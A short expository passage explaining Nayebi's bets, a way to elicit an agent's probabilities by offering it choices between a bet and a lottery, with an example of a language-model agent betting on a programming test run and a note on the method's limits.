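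Nayebi's bets avoid some of these problems because they don't require repeated tries or a way back to the same state, and an observer can offer them after any observation history. Nayebi suggests using them with the most advanced AI systems. For instance, one could give a language-model agent the log of a programming task and let it choose between betting that the next test run will succeed and a lottery ticket with a 70% chance of winning. If the agent's regret were low, a series of such choices would reveal a probability. An observer could check the regret on average by running the tests and comparing the agent's results with those of other bettors. But the bet doesn't affect the task, so the agent may predict the test run correctly and still not use that prediction when deciding what to do next.
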